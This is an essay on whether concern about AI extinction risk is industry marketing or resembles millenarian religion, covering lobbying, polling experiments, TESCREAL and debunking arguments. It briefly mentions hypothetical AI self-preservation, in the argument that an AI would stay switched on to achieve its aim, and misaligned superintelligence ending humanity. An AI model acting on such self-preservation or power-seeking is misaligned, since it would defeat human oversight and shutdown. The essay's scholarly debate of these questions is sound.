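Companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, recalls that American cigarette executives met in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. The nuclear industry also minimised its risks. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have a new strategy of talking up future catastrophe so that present harms look small. He notes that Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of the executives who signed observed it. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's warning about extinction and praising its voluntary rules.

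The timing would also make sense if people were reacting to the technology, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, a week before the call for a moratorium. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, drew the opposite lesson from the history of tobacco and energy, arguing that stressing future dangers would be a risky way to avoid regulation because frightened voters and politicians are likely to demand more of it.

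Share prices in September 2026 offered a small test of whether alarm is good for business. On the Monday after Amodei and Altman called for slower AI development, the Nasdaq fell 1 percent, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Free Press Journal's *AI Stocks Tumble In Asian Markets* reported that shares in chipmakers and in SoftBank, a large investor in AI, also fell. Lennard acknowledged the fall, but argued that the people who profit from the AI boom are probably the same people who would profit from spending on AI safety.

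One day of share prices is weak evidence, because investors were reacting to the prospect of a slowdown, whereas the marketing argument is that an impression of power attracts money over years. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enormous sums since their chief executives signed the extinction statement in 2023. But the fall in share prices suggests that asking for a slowdown costs shareholders money, at least at first.

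AI industry leaders also disagree with each other. The day after the fall, Amodei repeated his call at a conference in San Francisco, while the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gave the opposite advice: "Run as fast as you can." Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reported both remarks. Few companies have made more money from AI than Nvidia, so its chief executive would have a strong reason to raise the alarm too if alarm were such effective advertising.

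### Does the fear crowd out present harms?

The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The distraction claim could be true even if every executive were sincere.

Swoboda and colleagues turned the claim into a formal argument. The first premise is that talking about existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that these effects would distract people from present harms. For each effect, the philosophers asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract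 anyone.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the argument. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries, not just AI. Politicians were also still addressing present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They conceded that there may be trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

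One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a moratorium, so he has a stake in the answer. More seriously, most of these examples show only that present harms got some attention, not how much more they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made that comparison experimentally in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online studies between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and the rest British, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various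 outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The existential news items raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim were right, the same items should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

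| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The drop of 0.42, the only result that favours the distraction claim, narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. It did not recur in the larger Study 3, where people also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

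This is good evidence that a few alarming articles don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and weaker still about institutions. A participant can give every risk a high rating, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the similar point that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

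Evidence about institutions is patchy. In August 2023, a few months after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $0.57 million over five years. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are more worried about distraction. They reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They also cite critics who think that bills such as California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, steer lawmakers towards speculative threats.

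SB 1047 is a poor example of fear benefiting the AI industry. The catastrophic-risk bill did take up legislators' time, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it could burden California's AI companies.

Lennard found it suspicious that the warnings of September 2026 came just as opposition to data centres was growing. If the executives hoped to distract people from data centres, they failed. San Francisco halted construction of new ones in October, a month after Coxon's posts.

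Talk of extinction may not be a very effective distraction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who wanted to mobilise the public on AI, tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They concluded that campaigns about existential risk had not produced lasting mobilisation, and that people became more concerned when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health.

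### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument, and politicians could please both groups without anyone conspiring.

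Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay published by his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). His bootleggers are AI executives who would profit if regulation shut out start-ups and open-source software. Luccioni and LaCroix, who have little else in common with him, share this worry about licensing.

Andreessen did not apply the idea to his own side, where it fits just as well. Some opponents of AI regulation sincerely think the danger is imaginary, or want everyone to be able to build AI. Some, including Andreessen, have a great deal of money at stake. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), he and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. By April 2026 the two men had given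 another $25 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from a project that tracks political spending, says the committee mainly wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules.

Companies that voice the fear have also paid for political influence. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes a rival network called Public First, which supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a losing candidate for Congress who had written an AI regulation bill as a New York state legislator. AI companies,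 executives and investors gave more than $180 million to such groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

Lobbying is harder to interpret. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, reports that tech firms with large AI businesses spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025. They also lobby on many other subjects, so only part of that money can have gone to lobbying on AI, and the total doesn't show what they asked for.

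The AI super PACs' money achieved less than donors hoped. When Sledge wrote in late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which campaign-finance experts attributed to the industry's unpopularity. Most of the Republicans they backed went on to lose, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

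Politicians can gain from either position. Trump wants data centres built, and dismissing the danger as a hoax removes one argument against them. Campaign Legal Center says the AI industry was also among the donors who gave millions of dollars to his inauguration. Sanders may gain from the fear, since many voters dislike AI companies. Academic critics have a stake too, because researchers who study present harms compete for grants and public attention with those who study extinction.

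OpenAI's leaders have backed both sides. Altman supported slower development in September, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, was a main funder of Leading the Future. Luccioni and LaCroix would expect this, because a company that used fear as marketing would issue warnings and resist the rules that ought to follow from them. Anthropic has spent money supporting tighter rules, but critics can explain that too, by saying that regulation would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. Because critics can explain spending both for and against regulation, their account is very hard to test by looking at how companies and their leaders spend money.

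### What follows from a motive

Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 2 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and then hears an AI executive warn of extinction. If warnings are good for business, the executive might be 80 percent likely to give one whether or not the danger is real. The warning is then not evidence either way, and the reader should stay at 2 percent. Now suppose a well-informed scientist with nothing to gain would be 50 percent likely to give the warning if the danger were real, but only 10 percent likely if it were not. The scientist's warning is five times as likely if the danger is real (a likelihood ratio of 5), so the reader's estimate should rise to about 9 percent.

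An interested speaker's warning may therefore be worthless as evidence of danger, but that doesn't make it evidence of safety. A reader whom the executive's warning had made more worried should go back to 2 percent, but has no reason to go lower. Similarly, Andreessen's donations are a reason not to rely on his word that AI is safe, but they aren't evidence that it is dangerous.

A warning from executives would lower the estimate of the danger only if they were more likely to give it when the danger was unreal. Kayser-Bril comes close to arguing this, because he thinks AI companies advertise imaginary dangers to hide real ones. The claim that they hide real dangers has some support. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks. But if those risks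 were serious, the complaint is a reason for more concern about AI. AI companies also don't always hide such problems, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins of summer 2026.

The industry account is weakest at explaining concern among people who don't work for an AI company, such as Hinton and most of the academics in the 2024 survey. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* is discussed by Religion News Service, accept that some people who sign public warnings are genuinely concerned. They suspect others of seeking investment for their companies or funding for their research centres. The research centres do depend on donors, but so do most charities, including those that work on present harms.

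Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, extends the suspicion to whistleblowers. She accepts that their individual motives vary, but traces their warnings to TESCREAL, Torres and Gebru's label for the philosophies behind much of the AI debate. This shifts the explanation from profit to ideology. Wallens also asks why companies that fear extinction don't shut down their systems. One possible answer is that a company that stopped alone would leave the work to its rivals, so it has a reason to ask for a general slowdown instead. But a company that only wanted to look responsible might make the same argument.

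The fear is also older than the AI companies, though they may well have spread it and profited from it. In 1965, the mathematician Irving John Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known academic book on the danger, came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded.

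## How far the concern resembles millenarian religion

Many critics turn to religion to explain why people outside the AI industry fear extinction, since the industry's profits don't explain it. For decades, scholars have studied movements that await the end of the world, so the comparison can be specific. Existential-risk concern resembles those movements in its urgency and scale, but it lacks the happy ending that most definitions of millenarianism require. The belief that AI will bring immortality is a much closer match.

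### What makes a movement millenarian

Norman Cohn, a historian of medieval Europe, gave the classic definition of millenarianism in *The Pursuit of the Millennium*. The sects he described expected a salvation that would be *collective* (enjoyed by the faithful as a group), *earthly* (happening in this world, not in heaven), *imminent* (coming soon and suddenly), *total* (making life perfect, not merely better) and *miraculous* (the work of supernatural agencies).

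The religion scholar Catherine Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, quotes this list and explains that she widened it because some movements expect salvation in heaven, some expect a salvation that is less than total, and some don't think of the agents of salvation as supernatural. She defines millenarianism as the belief that a "divine or superhuman" agent, with or without human help, will soon bring about a collective salvation in which the faithful will prosper and the unpleasant limits of the human condition will disappear. Her examples include Mao's Great Leap Forward, the Khmer Rouge and Nazism.

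The statistician Cosma Shalizi used the word even more loosely in an online notebook, *Millenarianism* (1997). He applied it to any movement whose members think that the struggle between good and evil will soon reach a climax, that good will win, and that they will help bring about that victory or share in the reward.

Cohn, Wessinger and Shalizi all include salvation or victory in their definitions, so someone who expects AI to kill everybody, with nothing better to follow, is not a millenarian by any of them. Susannah Crockford does not require either in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021), her entry for the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements. She counts any belief in a sudden change that will either perfect humanity or destroy it. A critic who calls the fear of extinction millenarian needs a definition like hers.

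### Whom the scholars studied

Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, examined popular science books by writers who longed for intelligent machines, chiefly the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Critics often cite Geraci's work as if it were about people who fear AI. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarised the pattern in four parts. These writers divide the world into mind and body, and prefer mind. They feel alienated because brains learn slowly and bodies die. They expect a glorious new world of computation, and expect people to enter it by uploading their minds into machines.

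This closely resembles the resurrection of the faithful in purified bodies and has very little to do with Geoffrey Hinton's worries. Crockford's entry is also mostly about hopes. It covers eugenics, the freezing of corpses for later revival, and the singularity, a predicted moment when machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. It discusses the fear of extinction in a short passage on Nick Bostrom, who, Crockford notes, rejects predictions of a singularity. He warns instead that an AI told to make paperclips might use up everything in the universe to make them.

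The anthropologist Beth Singler studied people who are afraid. In one of the four essays that Geraci and Robinson introduced, she compared a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university with LessWrong, the online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded for rationalists. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death.) After attending the conference and reading the forum, she concluded that anxiety lay behind both the hope at the conference and the despair on LessWrong.

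Her main example from LessWrong was Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a member posted in 2010. In it, a future AI devoted to doing good could have done more good if it had existed sooner, so it might torment everyone who knew it was possible and did not help build it, including simulated copies of the dead. Forum members themselves compared this to hell and to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists.

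The basilisk is a weak example of concern about existential risk, even though it sounds religious. It threatens people who *fail* to build a superintelligence, whereas people who fear extinction mostly want nobody to build one yet. Yudkowsky also banned discussion of it, saying the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Singler's method could show that such ideas circulated and upset people, but not how many people believed them.

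### Thelot's six steps

Thelot's essay *The AI Apocalypse* (February 2026) is the most complete recent version of the comparison. Thelot lists six steps that most millenarian stories follow and finds all of them in the way people talk about AI. The last column of the table adds who actually believes each step.

| Step | Thelot's version for AI | Who mainly believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Human bodies and minds are flawed | Transhumanists |
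| Prophecy | AI will free people from their mortal bodies | Transhumanists |
| Tribulation | People lose their jobs and society is thrown into upheaval | People on every side |
| Existential risk | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity | People with existential-risk concern |
| Divine or supernatural intervention | A brilliant technologist makes AI safe | Some AI researchers |
| Utopia | Abundance, life on other planets, digital minds that live forever | AI enthusiasts |

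Concern about existential risk requires believing only the fourth step. Thelot acknowledges that the people building AI are optimists and that the fear comes from others, but still treats the six steps as one story. Some people believe most of that story, but others, including many of the academics in the 2024 survey, may believe the fourth step and think the sixth is nonsense.

The fifth step is also very easy to satisfy, because Thelot allows a secular version, such as scientists finding a last-second way to divert an asteroid. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to practise changing its path, and few people would call its engineers millenarians. If any successful rescue counts as divine intervention, a sensible plan for avoiding a disaster will also look religious.

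### Where the match is close

The concern most resembles millenarian religion in how soon it expects the danger, on timescales similar to those of medieval preachers. Jacob Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Evan Hubinger of the next ten years. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI more capable than Nobel prizewinners in most fields might be only one or two years away, though it could take much longer.

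Cohn's criterion that salvation be total fits nearly as well, since extinction would kill everyone. But by "total" Cohn meant that the whole of life would become perfect, which is the opposite outcome. Extinction would also be collective in a different sense, because it would happen to believers and sceptics alike, while the salvation Cohn described is for the faithful.

People who fear AI also tend to think that the present generation will decide the fate of all later ones. Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" that will test humanity. Shalizi points out that believers in a millenarian story have a role in it. Work on AI safety can give a young researcher a similar role. But people also feel that they are living at a turning point outside religion, sometimes with good reason, as officials did during the Cuban missile crisis.

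The movement has founding texts, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and Thelot finds classical end-times themes in the essays. Most academic fields also have founding texts, so a better test is whether members may reject them. Amodei dismisses one of the movement's oldest arguments, that training will inevitably make powerful AI systems seek power, as "a vague conceptual argument" that people mistake for proof, yet he remains one of the most prominent people warning about AI. By contrast, William Miller, a nineteenth-century lay scholar, interpreted the news of his day as the fulfilment of a timeline in the Book of Revelation, and a follower who rejected Revelation would have had no basis for believing him.

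The concern also has influential leaders. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, calls Yudkowsky "a kind of prophetic hero" to several groups of rationalists. That seems fair of some of his readers, but it doesn't describe everyone worried about existential risk, a group that also listens to Hinton, Bostrom and Amodei. These men disagree about how likely catastrophe is and what to do about it, and none can expel anyone from anything beyond his own forum or company.

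### Where it fails

The comparison fails most clearly because concern about existential risk doesn't require belief in anything supernatural. The danger is supposed to come from computer programs running on physical machines. Wessinger's wording narrows this difference, because a superintelligence would be superhuman by definition. But the superhuman agent she describes brings salvation according to a plan, while a misaligned AI would bring no salvation, which is why Thelot casts it as the Antichrist.

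Even the role of Antichrist fits AI badly, because the Antichrist is evil and the machine in the usual argument about misalignment is indifferent. The forecast lacks the struggle between good and evil that Shalizi puts at the centre of millenarianism, although some campaigners talk about AI companies in those terms.

Some religious believers, like those who fear AI, think catastrophe can be avoided. Wessinger describes "avertive apocalypticism", in which people expect an imminent catastrophe but believe they can prevent it. Members of the Church Universal and Triumphant chanted invocations for that purpose, and a Catholic group called the Baysiders prayed the rosary. Belief in an inevitable end therefore separates religion from concern about AI less clearly than people often suggest. The two differ more in their means of prevention. Longer testing, a treaty or a limit on computing power would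 work, if at all, by ordinary causes that an unbeliever can examine.

The same goes for the demand for regulation. Most proposals from people concerned about existential risk, such as safety tests before release, are of a kind that legislators already debate for drugs and aircraft. A ban on superintelligence goes further, but it would still need votes to pass, and inspectors and lawyers to enforce it.

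The use of probabilities is another real difference from millenarian religion. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction thinks that humanity will probably survive, whereas a prophet is unlikely to say that the prophesied event probably won't happen. The numbers may be little better than guesses, but people who give them allow that they could be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this much less. They claim in their title that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, which is closer to prophecy than Hubinger's position is.

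The last and probably most important difference is that existential-risk concern offers no salvation to those who hold it. A person who spends twenty years warning about AI can expect no better fate than one who dismissed the warnings. The sociologist James Hughes, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), observed that religions have rarely offered so bleak a prospect. Even the Norse Ragnarok, in which gods and humans are defeated, ends with a new earth and a few survivors living in peace. Hughes thought that the idea of an end with nothing after it became popular only in more secular times, particularly after the invention of nuclear weapons.

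Some people who fear AI expect a wonderful future if the danger passes. Amodei writes of "a hugely better world on the other side". Wessinger credits the folklorist Daniel Wojcik with the term "avertive millennialism" for religious versions of this belief, in which the chosen few avert the disaster and then enjoy a collective salvation. Amodei's better world isn't reserved for people who agreed with him, so the match is partial. Thelot would answer that it might in practice be reserved for people who can afford it. That is a serious worry about inequality, but it means people would be saved because they had money rather than because they shared a faith.

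### Sympathisers and communities

Shalizi gives several reasons why most people never become millenarians, one of which is that believing a millenarian story usually means joining the people who tell it. Joining can cut a person off from friends and relatives, who may now look like tools of the enemy, and being surrounded by other believers puts pressure on the person to stay.

Most people concerned about existential risk have made no such sacrifice. A professor who tells a survey that there is a 10 percent chance of extinction, and then carries on working as usual, has not joined a movement. The religion scholar Jacqueline Stone described a milder form of millennialism, which she called "managed millennialism", whose adherents expect salvation soon enough for their efforts to matter but not so soon that it disrupts their jobs and families. A critic could put the professor in that category,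 but would then have to include a doctor who worries about antibiotic resistance.

The comparison is much stronger for people who live, work and socialise almost entirely with others who share the fear, as some rationalists in and around Berkeley do. Singler found that even LessWrong's users varied in their attachment, from prominent contributors to people who only read the forum. Of those who answered a question about religion in its 2016 survey, 84 percent held no religious views. Most therefore had no conventional faith, but their community could still work like a congregation.

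### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think that the tight-knit communities and the AI companies share a creed, which they call TESCREAL, an acronym several critics have borrowed. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were an early group of transhumanists, singularitarians expect the singularity and want to bring it about, and cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through the universe.

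In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres traced the values behind this bundle to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argued that the movement's prejudices persist among people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly anything a person can, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid being held to account. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal.

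Ozy Brennan's published reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, called the seven movements no more than "a loosely connected group of beliefs" and asked whether the label is informative. It is informative about history, since several of the movements have shared members and forums, and Crockford also includes eugenics in her account of technological millenarianism.

But the label covers both people who long for superintelligence and people who dread it, so it is a poor guide to what anyone thinks should happen next. Gebru and Torres themselves urge researchers to work on well-defined tasks with safety protocols instead of trying to build AGI. Their position is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares want than to any large AI company's plans.

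Shalizi complains that historians habitually confuse the question of whether communism descended from millenarian religion with the question of whether it worked in the same way. Gebru and Torres's evidence bears mainly on descent. Even if their genealogy is entirely correct, it doesn't show that AI safety researchers now behave like members of a millenarian movement.

### Millenarian habits and real dangers

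Hughes's chapter is the most useful scholarly comparison, because he assumed that some catastrophic risks are real and asked how millenarian habits distort people's response to them. Bostrom co-edited the book it appeared in, so people worried about existential risk were publishing this criticism of themselves in 2008.

Hughes listed four habits to watch for. Two are errors of mood, utopian optimism and apocalyptic pessimism. The other two are fatalism, the belief that nothing will change the outcome, and messianism, the belief that one person, group or project has a unique part to play in securing it. All four lead people to neglect politics and collective action. He added that any of these attitudes may occasionally be correct, since humanity would be helpless against some cosmic disasters.

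Hughes also thought that millenarian alarm could be useful. In the late 1990s, some writers warned that old software, which stored years as two digits, might fail when 1999 became 2000. Some Christians saw a sign of the end times, and some secular people bought guns and generators. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment. Very little went wrong, and many analysts credited the repairs, though others still doubt that so much spending was necessary. Hughes contrasted this with American spending on bioterrorism after September 2001, which he thought apocalyptic fear had helped divert from likelier and deadlier threats such as pandemic flu.

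By Hughes's standard, existential-risk concern in 2026 is fairly free of fatalism, since many who hold it are pressing for new laws, but less free of messianism. A company that builds a technology it considers dangerous, because it trusts itself more than its rivals, comes close to believing that it has a unique role in history.

Amodei, who runs such a company, gave a similar warning against "quasi-religious" thinking in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. The warning was part of his advice to avoid "doomerism", which for him includes the belief that doom is inevitable. He considers that belief both false and self-fulfilling. In a footnote, he wrote that prophecies of salvation through AI are unhelpful for basically the same reasons.

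Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly" to look like the sensible middle. The objection has some merit, because Amodei complains about both excessive certainty and off-putting language, and only the first is a mistake about AI. His own essay describes a rite of passage, a short timescale and a better world to come, so it follows more of Thelot's six steps than a bare prediction of extinction does. He differs from the people he criticises mainly in that he admits his fears could prove unfounded and asks for limited rules until the evidence justifies stronger ones.

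### People who expect abundance or immortality

By the same test, the enthusiasts look more millenarian. Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045, which is less imminent than Coxon's deadline, but he expects a total salvation in which people merge with machines and live forever, and the universe itself later becomes intelligent. The chosen few in his account are the early adopters of the technology, who will live long enough to be uploaded. Moravec wrote that people who linger too long on "slow Earth" may be eaten by faster minds, and Hughes called this damnation for late adopters.

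Believers in the singularity are often fatalists too, but optimistic ones. Kurzweil insists that technological progress has accelerated through wars, plagues and depressions, so politics hardly matters. Some believers also have a personal stake in when the singularity happens. According to Epstein, Kurzweil takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day in the hope of living to see it. People worried about existential risk have no comparable reason to want their forecast to be true.

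A few enthusiasts openly treat AI or the singularity as a religious matter. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church called Way of the Future for the worship of a god based on AI. He closed it in 2021, gave its remaining funds of more than $172,000 to a civil rights organisation, and announced its return in 2023. Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity were "the same thing" to him.

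Most optimists about AI don't fit this pattern. Those who expect faster drug discovery and cheaper electricity are predicting mere improvements, which Cohn specifically excluded. They fit the pattern less well than Yudkowsky does, while Kurzweil fits it better than either. Marc Andreessen, who likened people worried about AI to a millenarian cult, belongs somewhere in between. The title of his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* suggests salvation, but the patient AI tutor he promised every child in it would be only an improvement.

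## Does looking like a religion make a belief less credible?

Critics who compare existential-risk concern to a religion usually want people to doubt it. In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) argued that the expectation of a world-changing superintelligence resembles religious claims that the end is near and is about as likely to be wrong. That conclusion doesn't follow from the resemblance alone.

### From resemblance to doubt

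Written out in full, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Existential-risk concern resembles millenarian religion.
2. People hold millenarian beliefs mainly because they need meaning, status or belonging.
3. So people probably hold existential-risk concern because of the same needs.
4. Those needs would produce the belief whether or not it was true.
5. So the concern is less credible than it would otherwise be.

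A shorter argument relies on how often predictions of doom have failed and needs no theory about anyone's psychology. People who say "cult" usually have the longer argument in mind.

The weakest step in discrediting a belief because it looks like a religion is inferring a similar cause from a similar appearance. Hospitals and monasteries both have uniforms, bells and fixed hours, but for different reasons. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that so many technological apocalypses have become popular, and have spread in such similar ways, that a common pattern is probably at work. But it treats the plausibility of each one as a separate question.

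### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, illustrates it with the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if that is true, refuting Marx still requires finding a flaw in the reasons he gave.

Some critics point to the religious origins of a whole tradition rather than one person's biography. Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* describes a 1949 argument by the philosopher Karl Löwith that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was the Christian expectation of the end of history in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people came to believe in progress because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive while their discoveries and inventions accumulated.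 He thought they then expected too much of the idea, such as a final purpose for history, because Christianity had taught them to look for one.

Moynihan finds religious echoes on both sides of the AI debate. Late medieval theologians, for instance, imagined an all-powerful God who wasn't bound by any human idea of goodness, much as AI researchers imagine a misaligned superintelligence. He doesn't conclude that the risk is unreal, though he is hardly neutral, since he is a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. He does think the echoes are a reason for people to check their own thinking for distortions. He suspects that one such distortion is the hope that a well-behaved superintelligence would settle every human question for good.

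### What a debunking argument has to show

The origin of a belief sometimes matters. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether an earthquake is coming has no justification for believing the result. Kahane calls such a process "off track" because it has no connection with the truth. Wishful thinking is a more common example. He mentions a doting mother who would admire whatever her son did.

A debunking argument uses this point to show that a belief is unjustified. It has two premises:

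- *Causal premise:* X explains why a person believes something.
- *Epistemic premise:* X is an off-track process.

The causal premise is much harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some off-track influences, meaning ones that don't track the truth. Kahane remarks that if Einstein had been more musical, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but that is no reason to doubt the theory. The premise holds only if off-track influences explain the belief so fully that they leave no room for any that do track the truth.

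A debunking argument also has to explain why the person *still* holds the belief. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because of later evidence. A debunker can object that the later reasons are only rationalisations, but must also show this.

The cause of a belief can also be a good reason to hold it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and supports the belief. Similarly, it would be odd to dismiss Geoffrey Hinton's fear of AI on the grounds that he has it only because he spent decades working on AI.

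Forecasts need slightly different treatment because a future event can't cause anyone to believe anything now. A cardiologist's prediction of a heart attack is well founded because it depends on the state of the patient's arteries. A critic of concern about existential risk therefore has to show that the concern doesn't depend on evidence available today, such as what AI systems can do and how they behave in tests.

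Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a person isn't justified in believing a claim, not that the claim is false. Kahane adds that such arguments are strongest when people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. That makes Evan Hubinger's estimate that the risk is more than 10 percent a better target than the argument that an AI with almost any aim would be more likely to achieve it by staying switched on. Unlike the estimate, that argument can be assessed without knowing who thought of it.

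### Do psychological needs cause the concern?

Applied to AI, the causal premise is that people fear extinction because they need meaning, status or belonging, and would fear it just as much if they had never heard the technical arguments. A good test would follow a large group of people for years and record what changed their minds, but the existing evidence is much weaker than that.

The need for meaning is a plausible motive. Some effective altruists have noticed that many members come from strict religious backgrounds, and have wondered whether those members are looking for a replacement, though this is an impression rather than a count. But members can also work on malaria or factory farming, so a need for meaning could explain why someone joined the movement without explaining why they came to fear AI.

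Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence as quickly as possible. Only later did he decide that it would probably kill everyone. A wish to play a grand part in history would explain either belief, so it can't explain why he switched from one to the other.

Religion News Service quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's remark that many of the people who warn of extinction have built their careers on AI, which suggests that status may be one motive for their belief. Hinton and many others did build their careers on AI, but people who build AI for a living have at least as strong a motive to believe that it is safe.

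Belonging is harder to rule out as a reason for the belief, as the case of Holden Karnofsky shows. In 2012 Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute and its arguments. By 2016 he had changed his mind and was directing large grants to AI safety. He published his reasons, so anyone can check them. But by 2017 he was also sharing a house with two AI safety researchers. Critics and defenders will disagree about whether his friendships or the arguments changed his mind, and quite possibly both did.

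Hinton is a harder case for the critic. In 2023, when he was in his seventies and had a long career behind him, he said that he had expected AI to surpass people in 30 to 50 years but no longer thought it was so far off. He changed his mind because the systems' performance had improved. Some people have also become less worried. Ben Garfinkel, who studied AI risk at Oxford, said in 2020 that the classic arguments for catastrophe were weaker than he had once thought, although he still considered the subject worth working on.

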